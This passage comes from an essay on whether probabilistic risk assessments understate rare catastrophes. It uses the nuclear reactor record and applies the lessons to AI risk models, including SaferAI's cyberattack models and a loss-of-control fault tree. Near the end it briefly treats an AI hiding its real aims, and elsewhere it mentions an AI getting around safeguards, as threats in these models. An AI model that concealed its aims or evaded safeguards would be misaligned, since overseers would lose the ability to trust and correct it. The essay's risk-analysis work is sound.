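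The record doesn't give the PRAs much support either. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, so the PRA estimates could be too low by a factor of ten and the record would barely show it. Narrowing the sample answers the objection but leaves too little data, because no single country has run enough reactors to test a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Near misses can add data. Analysts estimate the probability that each one would have ended in core damage, then add up these probabilities. Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues put the American rate since 1980 at about 1 in 17,000, close to the PRA estimates, and estimate a far higher rate before Three Mile Island. For Eastern Europe they get about 1 in 2,000 even without Chernobyl, compared with 1 in 9,000 for Canada and northern and western Europe. These differences favour the objection, and two of Wheatley's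 co-authors, Sornette and Kröger, themselves reported the hundredfold gap in losses. But the method takes its probabilities from PRA models, so a mistake in the models can also distort this check on them.

The same paper defends a limited kind of pooling. Most operating reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar threats, and every major accident had forerunners elsewhere. Fukushima's reactors resembled American ones such as Vermont Yankee, so the accident is hard to set aside as foreign. Insurers find stable patterns when they pool drivers and firms, even though both learn from their accidents. Pooling is thus a reasonable way to study how far PRAs can go wrong in general, but it can't show that a particular plant's PRA is wrong.

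### Why PRAs might run low

The total in a PRA is a sum of positive numbers, so a missing accident sequence, the source of completeness uncertainty, can only lower it. Errors in the failure rates of pumps and valves can raise or lower the total, so they may partly cancel.

Even a very detailed PRA can't be proven complete. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events, including aircraft crashes and a solar storm, and fills over 10,000 pages. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. The estimated total risk isn't necessarily 30% too low, because the missing sequences could add a little or a great deal to it.

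The Fukushima plant had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami was a common cause that disabled twelve at once.

The wave was also the kind of external hazard that many PRAs leave out. As an invented example, suppose a wave high enough to flood the generators arrives once in 1,000 years and damages the core half the time. This sequence alone would cause core damage once in 2,000 reactor-years. A PRA that omitted it could report core damage once in 100,000 reactor-years, even if every failure rate in the model were correct. PRAs have also usually treated each reactor separately, which leaves out the difficulty of managing three melting cores on one damaged site.

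Operators can make an accident worse or better. PRAs normally include unintentional human errors, but they can't list every decision people might make in a crisis. *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024) traces Fukushima's largest release to the failure to vent Unit 2's containment. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, which the tsunami also flooded, one external power line survived and the operators prevented core damage.

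Incentives affect what goes into the model. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, evidence of past waves higher than 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and the operator ignored it, "deliberately or not". So did the Japanese regulator, which they describe as captured by the companies it oversaw. The safety case left out the hazard even though people knew about it.

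Raju finds another sign of incentives in India's dispute over liability. If Kudankulam's core damage frequency were 1 in 10 million, insurance against the maximum compensation under Indian law would cost only about 2,500 rupees per reactor per year. Foreign suppliers still refused to accept liability, and Raju concludes that they don't believe their own figures. Raju acknowledges that they may also have feared that a government would ignore the legal limit after a disaster, but at the advertised accident rates even that risk would be cheap to insure.

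### Whether anyone can establish extreme reliability

In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor modelling. Engineers can usually check a reliability claim by observing the product in use, but checking a claim of one core melt in a million reactor-years would require millions of reactor-years of operation. They must instead rely on their understanding of the reactor, so they can be only as confident in the claim as they are in every test, theory and assumption behind it.

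For example, suppose a PRA gives a rate of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something that makes the true rate 1 in 10,000. The missed possibility adds 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, to the expected rate. That is ten times the PRA's figure, and refining the analysis of known sequences will not reduce it. Downer and Ramana add that a gap in the engineers' understanding undermines the reactor as well as the estimate, because the engineers used the same understanding to design the reactor.

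Their main example is the AP1000, a reactor whose manufacturer, Westinghouse, claimed it would have one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, objected to the design of the building around its containment vessel. One type of wall module, which made up about 60% of the wall, had failed a test for brittleness, and Westinghouse had replaced another test with computer simulations. The NRC replied that the failed test wasn't suited to the new design and that the simulations used conservative margins. Ma answered that nobody could know which values were conservative without first knowing how the structure behaved, but the NRC approved the design.

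Defenders of PRA also point to its conservative assumptions. Where analysts are unsure, they can choose the more pessimistic option, which raises the estimate. Many, for example, treat all core damage as a core melt. PRAs also give credit for emergency measures only if the operators have planned and practised them. These assumptions overstate the risk from the accident sequences in the model, but they don't account for sequences the model omits. Which effect is larger will vary from plant to plant, so conservative assumptions alone don't show whether a PRA overestimates or underestimates the total risk.

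Practitioners also say that PRA is chiefly a tool for finding weaknesses and comparing designs, and that specialists have long known not to read its totals as the true risk. Raju objects that WASH-1400 was meant to estimate that risk realistically, and that officials and vendors still quote the totals in public. Downer and Ramana's argument applies most strongly to those who quote rates of 1 in a million or less. The world's reactors have now run long enough to test the more modest claim of 1 in 10,000 at least roughly.

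## How the nuclear record is used in arguments about AI risk estimates

Writers on AI rarely, if ever, cite the accident counts. The studies by Lelieveld and colleagues and by Ha-Duong and Journé belong to a debate about nuclear power and seem to have had no influence on work on AI risk. People who bring reactors into the AI debate usually cite the best-known accidents or WASH-1400, and they draw quite different lessons from that 1975 study. Some AI researchers warn that formal models will underestimate the danger, but they base the warning on the scenarios such models leave out, not on accident statistics.

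### WASH-1400 as a success story

In the early 2010s, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote about the risks of advanced AI, cited WASH-1400 as an example of successful prediction. They wrote in a draft paper that Norman Rasmussen had analysed reactor safety before any nuclear accident and had still predicted details of Three Mile Island that earlier experts missed. Jonah Sinick checked the claim in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, part of a project on whether people can know in advance what to do about AI.

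Sinick concluded that the case had little bearing on that question. Many people were already worried about reactor accidents, and the study dealt with one specific technology. Rasmussen's team also made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few striking ones. A reader who searches the study's 21 volumes for a match with a later disaster will probably find one, such as the discussion of tidal waves as a possible cause of an accident, which looks impressive after Fukushima. Muehlhauser and Salamon left the claim out of the published paper, partly because they hadn't had time to check it.

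The draft was also wrong about the history, since several reactors had melted before 1975, including Fermi 1 in 1966. The predicted accident rate also looked too low at first. Sinick estimated that reactors had accumulated 500 reactor-years of operation by the time of Three Mile Island. At the predicted rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was only 2.5%. A reader replied that the worldwide total was closer to 1,000 to 1,500 reactor-years, which raises the chance to 5–7%.

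A weaker version of the claim holds up better, which is that a PRA can succeed at ranking the causes of accidents even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Rasmussen's team found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the spectacular ones regulators had concentrated on, and at Three Mile Island a stuck valve helped turn a minor fault into a core melt.

Other writers take the nuclear totals at face value. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating high-risk AI, says reactor designs must keep core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000, although the NRC's commissioners declined in 1990 to make that a licensing requirement. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Safety*, a guide to using PRA for AI systems, describes a core damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 as the "actual performance" of American plants. That rate was calculated rather than observed,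 and one melt in roughly 5,100 reactor-years can't confirm it.

The same guide includes a fault tree for harmful computer code that gets past four checks. Code review, automated analysis and testing each miss it 1 time in 100, and a human approves it 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. But if 1 piece of harmful code in 1,000 is subtle enough to defeat all four checks, the answer is about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The guide also gives its result "per year", although the calculation doesn't include how much harmful code arrives in a year.

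### An imperfect start worth copying

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, draws a more modest lesson. Its researchers compare current AI safety practice with nuclear regulation before 1975. AI companies mostly test what a model can do, and add safeguards once it reaches a capability level they have defined in words. Instead, SaferAI wants them to estimate the harm that could result. WASH-1400 had serious flaws, and the NRC disowned part of it, but Rasmussen's team wrote down its assumptions, which gave critics something specific to correct. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, also names WASH-1400 as a particular inspiration. Several of its authors work at SaferAI.

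In late 2025, SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in which the attacker uses AI. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, such as criminals who use ransomware against a small company. The basic calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The modellers split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. They first estimated every quantity for attackers without AI. They then asked experts how the quantities would change if the attacker had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (real software flaws that companies had paid people to find). The modellers fitted a distribution to each answer and combined the distributions in a Bayesian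 network, which links variables so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of others.

Nine cybersecurity experts answered the questions for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI also tried simulating the experts with large language models. On that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities roughly matched those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers matched less closely. Jackson and colleagues point out that using models this way is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure.

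The models produced some useful comparisons. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights on a machine than at spreading from it to others. With the best AI agents of late 2025, spreading became the more likely point of failure. A defender can act on this finding without trusting the estimate of total damage.

That total depends on SaferAI's assumption, familiar from nuclear PRA, that the quantities in its models are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is common in AI risk models and rarely justified. An AI that writes good malware will probably also be good at evading detection. Suppose experts give an attacker a 50% chance at each of five steps. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If all five estimates reflect the same doubt about whether the AI is good enough for this kind of work, the chance could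 be close to 50%. This shared dependence is the AI counterpart of a common-cause failure. Modelling the links between quantities is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten, and SaferAI worries that experts would estimate the links badly.

SaferAI hasn't yet checked the models against real attacks. Jackson and colleagues explain why this would be difficult even in cybersecurity, which has better data than other areas of catastrophic AI risk. Estimates of an attack's damage vary between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities seldom record whether AI played a part. Attacks without AI are also becoming harder to identify, so researchers are losing the baseline for measuring what AI adds. They can still test parts of a model, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI in a controlled trial and measuring how much it improves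 their performance.

### Whether detail makes up for omissions

One critic told SaferAI's researchers that it would be more accurate to describe the AI to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the likely yearly damage. The critic was mainly concerned that the models left out important factors. Many more criminals will try an attack if it proves profitable, and as losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. AI could also make entirely new attacks possible, or help defenders find flaws first. Any of these could change the damage estimate more than a better estimate of one step in an attack would.

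SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They also cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the answers. The critic was not persuaded by the greater agreement on narrow questions, arguing that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the model that connects the steps. The modellers' choice of model then hides that disagreement. The researchers conceded that their models' biggest weakness was probably treating the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed. They want to try both methods on the same scenario but haven't had the money or the experts' time.

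The critic has the stronger argument about totals, though a single overall guess wouldn't tell a defender where to spend money. An accident sequence missing from a nuclear PRA can only make its total too low, whereas a cyber model can also omit the defenders' response, which would make its total too high.

Jackson and colleagues come closest to claiming that formal models of AI risk will underestimate it. The workshop's participants suggested that many current methods effectively give a lower bound, because modellers can cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help compare safeguards but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Leaving out scenarios that add harm does lower the estimate, but the total could still be too high if modellers overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

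### Ranges, rules and thresholds

One response to poor data is to use broad bands instead of precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a band spanning, for example, a factor of ten, and to record their reasons. To avoid considering only the dangers people already talk about, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace forward from the system to possible harms and backward from those harms to their causes.

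Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing scenarios. A tenfold range might have covered the smaller of the gaps that Lelieveld and colleagues reported, a factor of 2, but not the larger one, a factor of 200.

Another response is to rely less on probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic rules, which require a system to withstand a specified event however unlikely it is. The paper recommends the same combination for AI but acknowledges that firm guarantees are an obstacle. Developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data and can't fully explain how the result works, so they can't give the guarantees that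 engineers can give about a machine they designed piece by piece. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

Deterministic rules also have a completeness problem, because someone must choose which events to guard against. For example, a seawall built for waves of a specified height gives little protection against higher ones.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered how companies should use AI risk estimates. In principle, they preferred risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, to limits on what an AI can do, because harm is what matters. But they judged the estimates too unreliable to determine whether a system is released, though they thought the estimates should inform that decision. They also warned that a numerical limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low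 estimates. Regulation has since moved towards more modelling. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk estimation, though Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term.

### The missing reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster needs either a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, or a reliable theory. Car insurers have a reference class. Astronomers have some of both for asteroids, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction from AI are guessing because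 they have neither.

Estimates of AI risk vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%, and months of discussion changed few minds. Personal estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% alongside the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

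A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks a thousandfold without anyone noticing. They also think that exaggeration is likely, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting.

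This is the reverse of the worry about PRA, but it doesn't show that AI estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible reasons for forecasters to underestimate the risk but deliberately set them aside, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. Who must justify a policy has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Why reactors supply no correction factor

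Even if PRAs have understated nuclear accident rates, there are good reasons not to multiply AI risk estimates by a similar factor. There is also no agreed estimate of that factor from the nuclear evidence.

Analysts build a PRA from parts such as pumps and valves, and a pump of the same model will behave much the same next year. Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI models don't divide into parts in this way and that developers keep changing them. An AI might also get around a safeguard in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Human attackers add a further difficulty, which nuclear analysts don't face with corroded pipes but do face with sabotage, because attackers look for the weakest defence and change their methods when it improves.

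AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of the reactor-year. Researchers could count models, users, tasks or hours of operation, and the same risk can look small in one unit and large in another. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm once in a million tasks. That is one incident in nearly three years if it performs 1,000 tasks a day, but 1,000 incidents a day if it performs a billion. Nobody could measure the frequency of a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as human extinction.

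The direction of the error is also uncertain. Even with thousands of reactor-years to examine, nuclear analysts disagree about whether the accidents left out of risk assessments outweigh the pessimistic assumptions in them, and AI researchers have no comparable record.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

One part of the nuclear lesson does carry over, and it needs no accident statistics: a small chance that the analysts are wrong can outweigh the risk they calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

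P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety study supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is 1 in a million for some AI system, that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1% if there were one. The overall probability is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. An independent argument for safety could lower it, because both arguments would then have to fail.

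A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a gap in a safety argument for a particle collider in New York. The gap turned out not to matter, but physicists had relied on the argument for five years before two researchers noticed the problem.

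The probability of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the overall probability depends directly on it. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the overall probability in the example would be only about 2 in a million.

The correction nearly always raises an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues stress that this doesn't apply to moderate estimates. The correction therefore matters for claims that an AI system is almost perfectly safe, and much less for the widely quoted estimates of AI catastrophe, which are mostly in the percent range.

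A recent fault-tree study shows the difference. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint from June, puts the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, or about 1 in 8. It lists six threats, and multiplies the probability of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. For an AI that hides its real aims, the central figures are

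0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. Adding the six results gives the total. A simulation then varied the inputs 1,000 times and produced a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is far too narrow to express uncertainty about the future of AI. The simulation drew each input independently, so high values for some largely cancelled low values for others. The total would be about 4% if every threat and safeguard figure were at the bottom of its stated range, and about 30% if every one were at the top. Errors could easily run in the same direction, since the inputs come from the same small literature and often from the same few authors. The preprint observes that its result agrees with expert opinion, but this agreement is weaker evidence because many of the inputs came from expert opinion.

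Even the range from 4% to 30% assumes that the six threats and their safeguards are the right ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance the model is badly wrong. The overall probability would fall to about 7% if the true risk in that case were 2%, and rise to about 31% if the true risk were 50%. The formula can be used to calculate how much the result depends on the model, but not to decide whether to raise or lower it.

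### What the incidents of 2026 could test

AI companies disclosed a number of incidents in 2026, but researchers can't yet use them to test estimates of catastrophic risk. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and researchers can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many systems were running, for how long and on what tasks. Companies also choose much of what they disclose, so a longer list could mean more accidents or more openness. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, should make the record more consistent.

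Researchers could treat AI incidents as near misses, as nuclear analysts do with reactor incidents. But to estimate how likely each one was to become a disaster, they would have to use the same untested models that the incidents were supposed to check.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed forecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about financial losses from cybercrime, the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model, and a smaller-scale harm caused by AI. As these forecasts come due, they will show how well the forecasters judge more common harms. They will show much less about how well the forecasters judge rare, extreme ones, because someone can predict ordinary cybercrime losses accurately and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the worst attack.
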